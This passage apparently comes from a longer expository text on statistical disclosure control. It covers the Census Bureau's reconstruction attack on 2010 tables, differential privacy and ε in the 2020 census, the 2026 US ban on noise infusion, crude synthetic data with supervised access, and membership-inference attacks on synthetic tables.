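Until 2008 the US National Institutes of Health allowed open publication of summary statistics from genetic studies because it believed that totals over many people could not expose any one of them. That year researchers showed that someone who had a person's genome and good data on the wider population could tell whether that person was among a study's patients or in its healthy comparison group. Abowd and Hawes recount that the institutes restricted access within weeks. The statistics had been just as revealing before the discovery, yet they would have passed any test based on the older methods.

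The absence of reported breaches is also weak evidence that records are protected. Jarmin and colleagues point out that an attacker exploiting a leak has no reason to report it. The Census Bureau investigates suspected breaches but generally does not confirm them publicly, and some data providers forbid users from claiming to have identified anyone.

Older methods also depend on secrecy. The Bureau kept the details of its 2010 protection confidential because it feared that outsiders could use them to undo it. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the method worked or what it did to the data. Jarmin and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found mistakes in earlier protection systems. Those mistakes came to light only because other sources on the same population disagreed with the published figures. An agency that uses differential privacy can publish every detail of its method except the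 random numbers it drew.

The guarantee still lets people draw conclusions about individuals from statistics. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in the 2020 census, so anyone can guess a particular resident's race and usually be right. The guess would be just as good if that resident had never filled in the form, so it does not count as a leak.

Bailie (2026), in *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations*, gives the example of a potato survey in an invented country, with the differential privacy parameter ε set to ln 2, or about 0.69. One respondent, Taro, does not want her neighbour to learn that she dislikes potatoes. A table published at this ε can at most double the neighbour's odds that Taro dislikes them. If the neighbour initially thought the probability was 50%, it can rise to at most 67%. Because privacy losses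 add up, a second table with the same ε raises the limit to four times the original odds, or a probability of 80%. Bailie calls this additivity both the main advantage of differential privacy and its main difficulty. Conventional checks look at one table at a time and can miss what several tables reveal together.

### The Census Bureau attacks its own tables

The Bureau protected the 2010 census mainly by swapping. It exchanged the records of some households with those of nearby households that had the same number of adults and children, and it was more likely to choose households that lived in small blocks or differed from their neighbours. It then published counts for every census block, which had 29 residents on average. Because it assumed that counts reveal less than records do, it published the swapped records themselves only as a 10% sample that identified no area with fewer than 100,000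 people.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. The final version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2025, refines figures that the Census Bureau had been releasing since 2019. The team used optimisation software to find individual records that reproduce every count in 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. Each record gives a person's block, sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity.

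The tables already show how many males and females each block has in each of 38 age bands, so the software only had to work out race and ethnicity. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, exactly one set of records fits the tables, and an attacker can establish this from public data alone. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the swapped file. For age bands, though not for single years of age, this largely answers *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022), which objected to an earlier version of the reconstruction because a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables. The reconstructed records matched people's real census answers 91.9% of the time when age only had to fall in the right band, and 46.6% of the time when it had to be exact.

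The reconstructed records have no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to two outside files that include names. It then looked up the real census answers and counted a person as re-identified if the race and ethnicity attached to their name agreed with the census.

- The first file combined names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that the Bureau had bought from four commercial data companies between 2009 and 2011. It was not very accurate, and only 37% of its entries agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age band. With this file the team re-identified 68.5 million people.
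- The second file used the block, sex and age in the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent records. With this file the team re-identified 208.5 million people, or 75.5% of those whose census records the Bureau could link to a specific person.

### Is the attack better than guessing?

Most Americans live among people of their own race, and a large block contains someone of almost any age, so some matches between reconstructed records and real people will occur by chance. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) estimated how many in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, and found that a random combination of age and sex matched somebody in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity is correct for 77.8% of people. Together these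 give a match rate of 40.9%, compared with the 46.48% that the Bureau was then reporting for its reconstruction with exact ages. Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation overstates chance matches because it lets many invented people match the same real person, while their own procedure removes each real person from the pool after one match.

Francis (2022) made the same point with real 2010 data in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*. He calls his procedure a "simple inference non-attack" because it only draws the kind of conclusion that a census is meant to support.

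Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, find a flaw in the confirmation step. Suppose ten women aged 22 to 24 live in a block and all are White and not Hispanic. Their reconstructed records are identical, so the attacker assigns the ten names to them at random. The Bureau then checks each name, age, sex, race and ethnicity against the census and counts all ten as correct, even though the names came from the outside file and nothing in the reconstruction tied any record to a particular woman.

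Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing is about as accurate as their attack for the population as a whole. They compared the attack with two guessers who see only the block's racial make-up. The modal guesser always picks the most common combination of race and ethnicity, and the proportional guesser picks each combination as often as it occurs. The table shows how often each was right about the people it matched.

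| People | Outside file | Attack | Modal guesser | Proportional guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Commercial | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone | High-quality | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed group | Commercial | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed group | High-quality | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The most exposed people are the only ones of their sex and age band in their block, differ from the block's most common race or ethnicity, and live in a block that can be reconstructed in only one way. If such a person had not answered the census, the tables would have had no entry for someone of that sex and age, and an attacker who guessed from the neighbours' answers would have been wrong. An attack that is right about these people 95% of the time must be using their own answers. This is the Lincoln County reasoning applied to people who differ from their neighbours.

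The group that most needed protection has 3.36 million members. Even with the high-quality file, the attack matched only 2.42 million of them and got 2.30 million right. Swapping, the old method, protected the other 940,000 or so, more than a quarter of the group, by moving them. The 2.30 million are about 0.8% of the people whom the Bureau could link, far fewer than the headline 208.5 million. A looser definition gives a larger number. Of the people who differ from their block's majority and live in blocks with fewer than 100 residents, 23.8 million belong to groups for which the attack was right more than half the time.

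*A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) adds that a real attacker could not verify the 95% or tell which individuals are vulnerable, because only the Bureau has the confidential answers. An attacker can see which blocks have a single solution and which reconstructed people stand out from their neighbours, but some of those people will belong to households that the Bureau swapped in from elsewhere. The Bureau used the true answers to pick out its exposed group, so an outsider choosing targets from the tables might be right less than 95% of the time.

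The two sides also disagree about how much harm such a leak would do. Ruggles and Van Riper say census answers are not very sensitive and are often easy to find in voter or property records. Abowd and colleagues say race and ethnicity are only an example, and that the same method could show whether someone is in a same-sex marriage, has adopted a child or has more people at home than the lease allows. Muralidhar and Ruggles answer that the Bureau has never published a reconstruction that includes family relationships, and that the tables may contain too few cross-tabulations to determine them. They also know of no documented case in which anyone identified a real person from published census tables.

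The critics' own work supports the claim that the Bureau's tables were equivalent to a file of records. Muralidhar and Ruggles show that subtraction between a few tables is enough to recover everybody's sex, age group, race and ethnicity in 88% of inhabited blocks. They present this as a criticism of the Bureau, which had credited the attack to modern computing power. The remaining dispute is whether an attacker gains anything by having such a file. The gain is close to nothing for most people, but large for a few million who differ from their neighbours.

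### Artificial people in the 2020 census

The Bureau announced in September 2017 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. Its system, the TopDown Algorithm, works in three stages.

1. It counts people by combinations of characteristics, such as Hispanic adults, at every geographic level from the whole country down to the block, and adds random noise to the counts. The noise takes whole-number values from a bell-shaped distribution, so small changes are common and large ones rare.
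2. It looks for counts that stay close to the noisy ones but could describe a real population. They have to be whole numbers, none may be negative, and the counts for small areas have to add up to those for larger ones.
3. It writes out one artificial record for each person in the adjusted counts and makes the published tables from these records.

Suppose an area has two blocks, with four residents over 85 in the first and none in the second. Adding noise might change the block counts to seven and minus one, and the area total to five. The closest acceptable solution gives the first block five residents over 85 and the second none. The Bureau then creates five artificial people in the first block and counts them.

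A 2020 table is therefore a tally of synthetic people with a differential privacy guarantee. The second and third stages work only from the noisy counts, so they do not weaken the guarantee. It also no longer matters whether the Bureau publishes tables or records, because attackers who reconstruct records from the tables get only the synthetic ones.

A few figures are exact: each state's total population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student halls. In 2010 the Bureau also kept every block's total population and number of adults exact.

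Abowd and colleagues ran the 2020 system on the 2010 data and repeated their attack. For the most exposed people and the high-quality file, the attack was right 21.8% of the time, about the same as the proportional guesser. When they instead swapped 5% of households, it was right 97.4% of the time, and when they swapped half, it was right 77.9% of the time. They also found that the method of the 1970s and 1980s, which leaves out tables that describe too few people, would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states need to draw voting districts.

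Noise visibly distorts data for small places. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a house with at most five residents that appears in the published data with 14. Muralidhar and Ruggles list blocks with children but no adults, blocks with people but no households, and inhabited blocks that lie entirely under water. In *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, Ruggles (2024) objects that the system deliberately adds error to every population figure for places smaller than a state, including cities and counties. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) calls confidentiality an important but "not overriding" objective.

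### What an ε of 19.61 means

The Bureau announced an ε of 19.61 for the redistricting file, the first detailed product of the 2020 census. According to Muralidhar and Ruggles, it had first released trial data at a much stricter ε of 4.2, raised ε to 10.61 after users complained about errors, and raised it again when they were still unhappy. A later file with more detail on age, sex and households has an ε of 39.91 for data about individuals.

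Under the usual interpretation, these ε values guarantee almost no privacy. With an ε of 19.61, one person's answers could make a result about 330 million times more likely. Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, has suggested values such as 0.01, 0.1 or ln 3 (about 1.1). Frank McSherry, another co-inventor, called Apple's use of 14 per day "relatively pointless". Muralidhar and Ruggles conclude that the 2020 data offer "neither privacy nor accuracy". People who worry about privacy think the ε is far too large, while people who use the data for research think the Bureau should not have added noise at all. They were still arguing when a US ban on noise infusion came in 2026.

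Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) show in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* that the Census Bureau's ε of 19.61 makes the guarantee look weaker than it is. They traced the figure to a simple sum of 17.14 for the data on people and 2.47 for the data on housing units. Adding the two in the Bureau's own accounting system before converting to ε gives 17.44. But the larger distortion comes from summarizing the guarantee as a single ε, with δ fixed at one in ten billion, as Gomez and colleagues found for DP-SGD.

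Terada and colleagues therefore calculated the limits directly. Their attacker knows everything about the database except which of two possible records one person has, and tries to tell which from the published data. They then calculated which ε, with δ = 0, would give the same limit.

| False positive rate | Highest possible true positive rate | Plain ε with the same limit | Estimated true positive rate of the best attack |
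|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 48.7% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74.2% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84.4% |

The last column comes from treating the noise as an ordinary bell curve, which gives a close estimate but not a proven limit. So the redistricting file protects people roughly as a plain ε between 3 and 4 would, not one near 20. This is still a modest promise, because at a false positive rate of 1%, the proven limit allows an attack to succeed about 70 times as often as a blind guess. But the calculation assumes an attacker with nearly complete knowledge, which hardly anyone has. It also leaves out whatever an attacker can learn from the figures the Bureau published exactly.

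The Bureau may also have added more noise than it needed. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (Su, Su and Wang, 2026) shows, through an exact calculation for the later, more detailed file, that the Bureau could have reduced the variance of the noise by 15% to 25% while keeping the same guarantee.

With settings like these, the Bureau relied on testing as well as the mathematics. When its policy committee approved the final settings for the detailed file in October 2022, it had the results of the simulated attack on data from the new system. Yet those who trust only a mathematical guarantee argue that a failed attack proves little about the next one. The guarantee still limits the risk, which the SIPP tests could not do, but when ε is large the limit is high, and the agency goes back to testing to find out how far below it the actual risk is.

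### Other agencies' synthetic records

A national census suits differential privacy unusually well because it has few variables, covers everyone and is published in a planned series of tables. Bailie, who wrote his paper while at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, thinks most official publications need more research before differential privacy is applied to them, especially when the agency doesn't know in advance which statistics it will want to release. Surveys are harder because one respondent may represent thousands of people. A different answer from that respondent can shift a published total a lot, and hiding the shift takes more noise. Jarmin and colleagues also treat complex weighted surveys as an open technical problem.

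The Census Bureau first used the approach in 2008, on a simpler dataset behind OnTheMap, a website that shows where the workers of an area live. The underlying records pair workplaces with home addresses, so a worker who commutes from a remote block could easily be recognised. The Bureau replaced the home blocks with artificial ones. For each workplace area, it took the real pattern of home blocks, added a small amount to the counts for the possible blocks, and drew artificial workers from the result. The SIPP team had done something similar with its survey weights, but only the OnTheMap researchers calculated how much they had to add to meet a formal definition of privacy.

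The strict definition was too demanding. The country has millions of blocks, and adding enough noise to all of them would have filled the map with absurdly long commutes. The researchers narrowed the set of possible home blocks and accepted a looser version of differential privacy, in which the limit may fail with a small probability. Bailie is wary of such allowances. He notes that a procedure satisfies the common (ε, δ) definition even if it publishes the entire confidential dataset with probability δ, as long as it otherwise protects the data perfectly. Terada and colleagues point out that the accounting system behind the 2020 census rules out that kind of total failure, even though the published ε and δ do not show it.

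In 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics made a differentially private synthetic version of a dataset that links people's 2011 census answers to death registrations. The real dataset lets researchers study how death rates differ between groups, and it is far more sensitive than a table of ages and races. The Office counted how often values of selected variables occur together, added noise to the counts, and drew artificial people from a model fitted to them. As in the 2020 US census, the generator works only from noisy counts. A relationship the Office did not measure appears in the synthetic records only as far as the measured ones imply it.

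## The case for crude synthetic data and controlled access to real records

Statisticians who build synthetic files and computer scientists who insist on differential privacy both want to publish a detailed file, though they disagree about how to make it safe. Many custodians of public records, especially in Britain, would rather release synthetic data too simple to reveal anyone. Researchers would use it to learn what the records contain and to test their code, then answer serious questions using the real records, under supervision. The public file would contain so little about any individual that nobody would have to decide whether a match rate of 1% or an ε of 19.61 is acceptable. In exchange, staff would have to supervise access to the real records, and researchers would have to wait for them.

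British agencies keep administrative records in trusted research environments, which are secure systems without internet access where approved researchers work under supervision and staff check every result before it leaves. Approval can take a long time. In *It does what it says on the tin*, Raab (2026) lists four possible uses of synthetic data for people who don't yet have access: replacing the real data in research, planning a project, learning to use the records, and writing code in advance. ADR UK, a publicly funded body that helps researchers use administrative data, recommends low-fidelity synthetic data, which keeps the format of the records but does not try to reproduce relationships between variables. This kind of data works well for writing code in advance and is of limited use for planning and learning.

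### Building records from coarsened tables

The crudest synthetic data uses only public documentation, such as the names of the variables and the codes and ranges they can take. It uses no real records, so UK data protection law does not apply. The next version also copies the distribution of each variable separately. If 2% of patients have a certain diagnosis, about 2% of the invented patients get it, whatever their age or occupation. Ines Varga's job and her leukaemia could both appear in such a file, but nothing would connect them. NHS England has published artificial hospital records in a pilot of this kind.

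Copying even one distribution uses real data, and a count of one could still show that somebody in the records has a rare disease. The custodian therefore checks the counts first, which is easy when each variable has only a short list of them.

Raab wants to go further and keep relationships between pairs of variables. She would let the generator use only tables the custodian would be willing to publish. She tried this on 51,064 heads of household in Edinburgh from the 1901 census of Scotland, with 11 variables such as age, occupation and whether the household had servants.

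1. She capped extreme values, grouped ages into ranges and merged rare categories. She also removed a few records that stood out, including three fishers and seven households where children lived in the care of servants.
2. She made a table for every pair of variables, 55 in all.
3. She looked for counts below a disclosure limit, the smallest number of people a custodian will show in one cell. Custodians usually set it at 5 or 10, and she used 10. In 29 of the 55 tables, at least one count fell below it.
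4. She replaced every count in every table with a multiple of ten, so that 0 to 9 became 10, 10 to 19 became 20, and so on.
5. Because this always rounds up, the tables now described 220 people too many on average. Subtracting 5 from every cell cut the excess to 27.
6. She fitted a single large table to all 55 small ones and drew artificial households from it.

The table shows what happened to the heads of household who were employers.

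| | Other | Own means | Retired | Unemployed | Working | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real count | 10 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 3,398 | 3 |
| Only counts under 10 raised to 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 3,398 | 10 |
| Every count coarsened | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 3,400 | 10 |
| After subtracting 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 3,395 | 5 |

Raising only the small counts would not have been enough. Among people living on their own means, one was an employer, 29 were workers, and 2,605 had a blank employment status. If another table gives the total of 2,635, anyone can subtract 2,605 and 29 to find the single employer. Statisticians call this differencing. Once every count is coarsened, the same subtraction gives minus five, and the real number could be anything from zero to nine.

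The fitting step uses an algorithm from 1940 called iterative proportional fitting. The large table has just over 50 million cells, one for every possible combination of the 11 variables. The algorithm starts with the same number in every cell and adjusts the cells to match one small table at a time. If the large table holds 400 single women and the target is 300, the algorithm multiplies every cell for single women by 0.75. Adjusting for the next small table slightly worsens the fit to the previous one, so the algorithm cycles through the small tables until all 55 roughly fit. This took about 25 minutes on an ordinary laptop. The artificial households matched the real ones closely on pairs of variables and somewhat less well on combinations of three, particularly those involving sex and age.

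Raab calls the result high-fidelity, so "crude" describes it only loosely. It still fits this position because of what goes into it and because it is meant for planning and teaching. Users also know exactly which relationships the custodian tried to keep. Raab also tried a differentially private version, splitting an ε of 1 or 10 equally among the 55 tables. Even at ε = 10, each table gets only 0.18, and the noise left the data with very little value. Using fewer, better-chosen tables might work better.

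### What to check before release

The checks come from the rules that British research environments already apply to ordinary tables. Staff look for counts below the limit. The custodian should treat a zero like any other small count, because it reveals that nobody in the group has the characteristic, unless the combination is impossible, such as a five-year-old with a driving licence. Specialists at the University of the West of England also advise staff to examine every combination of published tables for differencing. Raab finds this very tedious with a large set of tables and avoids it by coarsening everything.

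She still recommends measuring the disclosure risk of the finished synthetic file. The simple measures available, including some she proposed, assume a naive intruder who takes the synthetic records for real ones. They do not cover an intruder skilled enough to analyse the file properly.

Raab also doesn't rule out an algorithm that works backwards from the coarsened tables to the real counts. Each coarsened count could stand for ten real values, so a table with 18 cells could have come from 10¹⁸ different originals, but the known totals and the other tables eliminate many of them. The 2010 census had the same reconstruction problem on a much larger scale. It published about a hundred statistics for every answer it collected, whereas Raab's 55 tables contain 2,120 counts, or one for every 24 households. That is too little to rebuild all the Edinburgh records, but an attacker might still recover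 a few of the small counts.

### Validation and the people who run it

A researcher who has written code on synthetic data eventually needs results from the real data. In validation, the agency runs the code on the confidential file, checks the output and sends back what it can release, so the researcher never sees a confidential record. Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, describe how this worked for the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which they helped run.

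An outside researcher submitted a short application, downloaded the synthetic file, developed an analysis on it and sent in the code, which had to meet the Bureau's standards. Employees read the code, ran it on the internal file, checked the results for disclosure risks and released whatever passed, nearly all by hand. Programs often failed because the researcher had left out a component or used a different version of the software, and somebody then had to find out why.

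Stanley and Totty doubt that a system run like this could serve a survey with many users. They suggest software that inspects code for problems, containers that package a program with everything it needs, and partly automated disclosure review. More accurate synthetic data would also help, because researchers who trusted it would request fewer validations. The SIPP file was often good enough for averages and simple models, but researchers may not believe that without checking. With the crude files recommended in Britain, every real question would have to wait for validation.

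Economists are used to looking at the data, changing their question and trying again. The system makes this slow because each look means another request. Stanley and Totty see an advantage in the restriction, since researchers who must settle their analysis before they see the real results have less chance to keep trying until something looks significant.

Every released result is still a statistic about the same real people, so privacy losses add up as they do with published tables. But the agency knows who requested each result and can refuse requests, which it cannot do once a file is public.

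### Tiers of access

The Census Bureau asked the National Academies how to protect the Survey of Income and Program Participation. The survey releases about 2,900 variables, of which the synthetic file uses only a limited number, and it follows households month by month for four years, so a divorce or a lost job can help identify a family. Researchers could download a public file with some details removed or apply to use the full data in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure facility that requires approval, fees and background checks. The panel's 2024 report called these options inadequate. The public file would probably have to lose more detail as outside databases grew, and moving its many users into the data centres would overwhelm the staff who review results.

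The panel wanted to keep the public file and add two levels of access between it and the data centres. The first was an online table generator, which would refuse tables with too few people in a cell and add noise to the others. It would not satisfy most current users, whose analyses are complex. But it could help them prepare proposals, and it might attract people who find the public file too difficult. The second was secure online access to more detailed data, with a signed agreement, penalties for misuse and a review before any output left the system. The panel thought secure access was the most practical option in the short term because it needed new infrastructure but no special software.

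The panel gave synthetic data a supporting role. No available software could synthesise a file of that size and complexity, so the panel suggested synthesising only selected sensitive variables. It also asked the Bureau to automate validation.

### The 2026 ban on noise

Two years later the US government ruled out some of these tools. The Commerce Department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect on 4 June. It covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles figures such as gross domestic product. Both must prefer coarsening, which means rounding, grouping or giving ranges, and may leave values out only as a last resort. Neither may use noise infusion, defined as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset, for any statistical product. The confidentiality laws still apply.

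The order does not mention synthetic data or swapping, but the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published on 17 August, counts both as noise infusion. The ban therefore covers the swapping used in the 2010 census as well as the differential privacy used in 2020.

Synthetic data has kept a smaller role. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports that guidance updated on 31 July by the Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board lets staff use synthetic data to fill in missing answers, model small areas, run simulations and let researchers develop code for validation. Staff may not use it as the final protection for a published product, which is how the Bureau has protected sensitive values in the American Community Survey. Brookings' *What's the noise?* lists the SIPP Synthetic Beta and its validation process as exempt.

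The rules allow some random methods. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) notes that the Bureau may still publish a random subsample of records or round counts up or down at random, because neither changes the underlying records. The Bureau could also publish coarsened tables like Raab's. But apparently it could not publish artificial households drawn from those tables, except for purposes such as testing code, even though the households would reveal nothing that was not already in the tables.

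The official reason, according to the Bureau, is that noise had raised concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. Its acting director, George Cook, told a meeting of statisticians in Boston on 2 August that the order meant the Bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected". Officials at the meeting argued that users find noise hard to understand but can see when a number is rounded or missing.

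Critics reply that confidentiality laws still require some protection, and that without noise, agencies would have to provide it by publishing less. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, points out that the Bureau chose differential privacy for 2020 because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the reconstruction attack. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) predicts that the order will lead to less privacy, less usable data or both, and says that noise is often more accurate than rounding. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say the order brings disclosure review closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

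The critics have the stronger argument about accuracy, because rounding changes numbers too, as Raab's 220 surplus people show. The claim about visibility has more merit, because users could not easily predict the errors that the 2020 system introduced when it turned noisy counts into a plausible population. But the order also bans simple noise that an agency could describe exactly. Michael Hawes, a Census Bureau statistician who chaired the Boston session, told the audience that consequences were "unavoidable."

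The first effects of the order appeared in the American Community Survey, the main source of local figures on income, housing and education between censuses. On 4 August the Census Bureau announced that it could not yet give a release date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was still assessing the order's impact. In September, more than 100 organisations wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the delay (The Census Project, 2026). The estimates came out on 29 October, the first from the survey under the new policy (CTData, *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026).

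That release was an easy case because the Census Bureau publishes one-year estimates only for places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a shorter set of tables. Small places depend on the five-year estimates. On 4 December the Bureau said it was working toward releasing the 2021 to 2025 estimates in January 2027. Those will not show the full effect either, because four of the five years have the old protection. The Bureau expects to finish the transition by 2029.

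Other products are changing at different speeds:

- The Bureau of Economic Analysis applied the policy to its figures on new foreign investment on 10 June, six days after the order.
- The Census Bureau's Quarterly Financial Report will go back to suppression, and staff are looking for a replacement for the noise in County Business Patterns, which counts businesses and jobs by area.
- The programme behind the OnTheMap commuting data will keep using noise for now, because agreements with about a dozen states require it.
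- For the 2030 census, the Bureau had planned on noise and has had to redirect its research. It intends to publish a trial product in mid-2027.

The last census redistricting file without added noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block-level figures only for some areas. Suppression is unlikely to preserve much more, because the Bureau found in tests on the 2010 data that it could remove most of the block tables that states need. Jarosz and colleagues also report that leaked planning documents cite the order as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 form.

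Researchers who lose detail in the public files will turn to the secure data centres, as the National Academies feared. Rural areas may have the greatest need for detailed data and the least access to it. Kansas has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people, and APDU doubts that such communities have the money or staff to apply for access. The United States is moving toward crude public data and supervised access to real records without having built the intermediate levels that the panel recommended.

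### Training a model this way

A hospital that took this position would split the work of fine-tuning a model between outside engineers and its own staff. The engineers would receive crude synthetic notes with the headings, file format and typical length of real ones, but invented content. They could use these to write the programs that load notes, remove names, run the training and score the result. Hospital staff would inspect the programs and run them on the real notes inside a secure system, much as the Census Bureau ran researchers' code.

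Engineers could use the crude notes to check whether the programs run, but not whether the model learns anything useful. Real notes have misspellings, missing sections and odd abbreviations that the invented ones lack, so some failures would appear only when the programs ran on the real records, and the engineers could not look at the note that caused them. Each attempt to improve the model would need another run and another set of scores. The hospital would also need staff who understand both the training and the privacy risk.

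The output is also harder to review. The Census Bureau's staff reviewed tables of estimates, which a person can read line by line, but nobody can review billions of model weights that way. A model trained on real notes can also reproduce them, as the family-practice experiment showed. The hospital would have to guard the model as carefully as the archive, restrict it to staff who may already read the notes, and let only the scores leave. That could work for drafting the hospital's own discharge letters. To license the model to a smaller clinic, it would need some other protection, such as differential privacy during training.

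## Who stays exposed in synthetic tables

The crude files that British custodians recommend contain too little detail to reveal much about anyone. Most synthetic tables are far more detailed, and their defenders argue that no record in them belongs to a real person. That argument holds up well for people who resemble many others but fails for some unusual people, as an example with ten incomes shows.

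### One large income

Nine patients of a small clinic earn $40,000 a year and the tenth earns $400,000. The clinic fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the ten incomes and draws invented incomes from it. The curve has a mean of $76,000 and a standard deviation of $108,000, so about a quarter of the invented incomes exceed $150,000 and nearly as many are negative. Without the tenth patient, the standard deviation would be zero and every invented income would be $40,000.

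A synthetic table of ten people therefore has a 94% chance of including an income above $150,000 if the high earner was a patient, and no chance otherwise. Somebody who knows what this person earns, and that the other patients earn far less, can conclude from such an income that the person attended the clinic, even if no invented patient resembles the real one. The highest of the ten invented incomes averages about $242,000, which is $158,000 less than the person earns.

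A better model weakens the signal but does not remove it. If the model uses the logarithm of income, as survey statisticians often do, only about 6% of invented incomes exceed $150,000, but a table of ten still has a 44% chance of including at least one. A larger dataset may not hide the high earner either. If the incomes of 999 other patients are normally distributed with a mean of $40,000 and a standard deviation of $15,000, adding the high earner raises the standard deviation to about $18,800. That increase is several times what chance would usually produce.

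### Comparing tables made with and without a person

Real tables have many columns, and an attacker can't tell in advance which figures one person will shift. A computer can learn this by trial. The attacker needs the person's record, the generator's program and a collection of similar real records, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw many training sets from the similar records, run the generator on each, and label the resulting tables "without".
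2. Add the person's record to the same training sets, run the generator again, and label the new tables "with".
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups of tables apart.
4. Give the classifier the published table.

*Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) used shadow models, which are generators the attacker trains, in what became the standard early test of synthetic tables. The test used hospital stays in Texas and a sample from the 1994 US census, generating 1,000 synthetic records from each set of 1,000 real ones. The attacker had 10,000 similar records and trained ten shadow models, then targeted five people chosen at random and five with rare values, such as very high hospital charges.

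The "privacy gain" measures each person's protection as 1 minus the difference between the attack's true and false positive rates. If the attack classifies a person as present in 60% of the tables made with their record and 20% of those made without it, the gain is 1 − (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.6. A gain of 1 means that the table does not help the attacker, and a gain of 0 means that it protects the person no better than publishing the real records would.

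The randomly chosen people had gains close to 1. Four of the five unusual hospital patients had gains below 0.8 with all three ordinary generators tested. One had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, a neural network generator, so the attacker was almost always right about that patient.

The protection was also hard to predict. The simplest generator copies how often each value appears in each column but ignores links between columns. On the census data, the worst-protected person had a privacy gain of 0.64 when the attacker used summary statistics. When the attacker used correlations between columns, a different person was worst protected, with a gain below 0.32. To predict the risk, a data holder would have to guess which features an attacker will examine and which of those the generator preserved.

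Older methods were not safer overall. Stadler and colleagues also tested a procedure described by NHS England, which groups values, caps extreme ones and deletes rare records. Two of the five unusual patients were well protected because the procedure was likely to delete their records. The other three had gains of 0.3 or less against at least one attack. A synthetic table from a Bayesian network, a chain of simple models like the one in the survey example, raised each of those three patients' lowest gain to at least 0.48, but lowered one well-protected patient's gain from 1.0 to 0.62.

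Differential privacy should have protected all five. Since the true positive rate cannot exceed e^ε times the false positive rate, the difference between the two is at most e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.1 this is about 0.11, so the gain should be at least 0.89. Yet with two published generators set to ε = 0.1, two hospital patients had gains below 0.1. The fault was in the software. Both programs read the range of each numeric column and the list of possible categories from the private data, a step the guarantee did not cover, so one patient's unusually large bill could widen the range of the synthetic bills. After Stadler and colleagues supplied the ranges and categories separately, most gains rose to the expected level.

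### Finding the people most at risk

Attacking one person's record with thousands of shadow models took between 1.5 and 6 hours in *Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guépin and colleagues, 2023), or up to 250 days for a table of 1,000 people. Earlier researchers therefore tested only a few people, picked by hand, and could easily have missed the most exposed ones.

Meeus and colleagues proposed a quick way to choose whom to attack: rank people by their average difference from the most similar people in the real data. Ines Varga, the ferry pilot with hairy cell leukaemia, would rank high because even the patients most like her differ from her in several ways. Attacks on the people at the top of this ranking had an AUROC 7.2 percentage points higher, on average, than attacks on people chosen by earlier methods. The attacks failed against a differentially private generator at ε = 1.

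Deleting the most vulnerable records and publishing the rest may leave other people more exposed. If the clinic deletes its highest earner, for example, somebody else becomes the highest earner. Meeus and colleagues cite earlier work on machine-learning models in which removing the most vulnerable records made some of the remaining ones more vulnerable.

Later, stronger tests found that the risk extends to people who do not look unusual. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) attacked each of 1,000 people in a sample of the census data, using a Bayesian network as the generator and 1,000 shadow models per person. The AUROC was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54. Each attack was scored on 1,000 further tables, so an AUROC of 0.6 is very unlikely to be luck. Many of these people were not among the 100 that the *Achilles' Heels* ranking picked out. The 2022 tests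 may therefore have found near-perfect protection for ordinary people partly because they used few shadow models and only five randomly chosen people per dataset.

### Why the distance check misses these leaks

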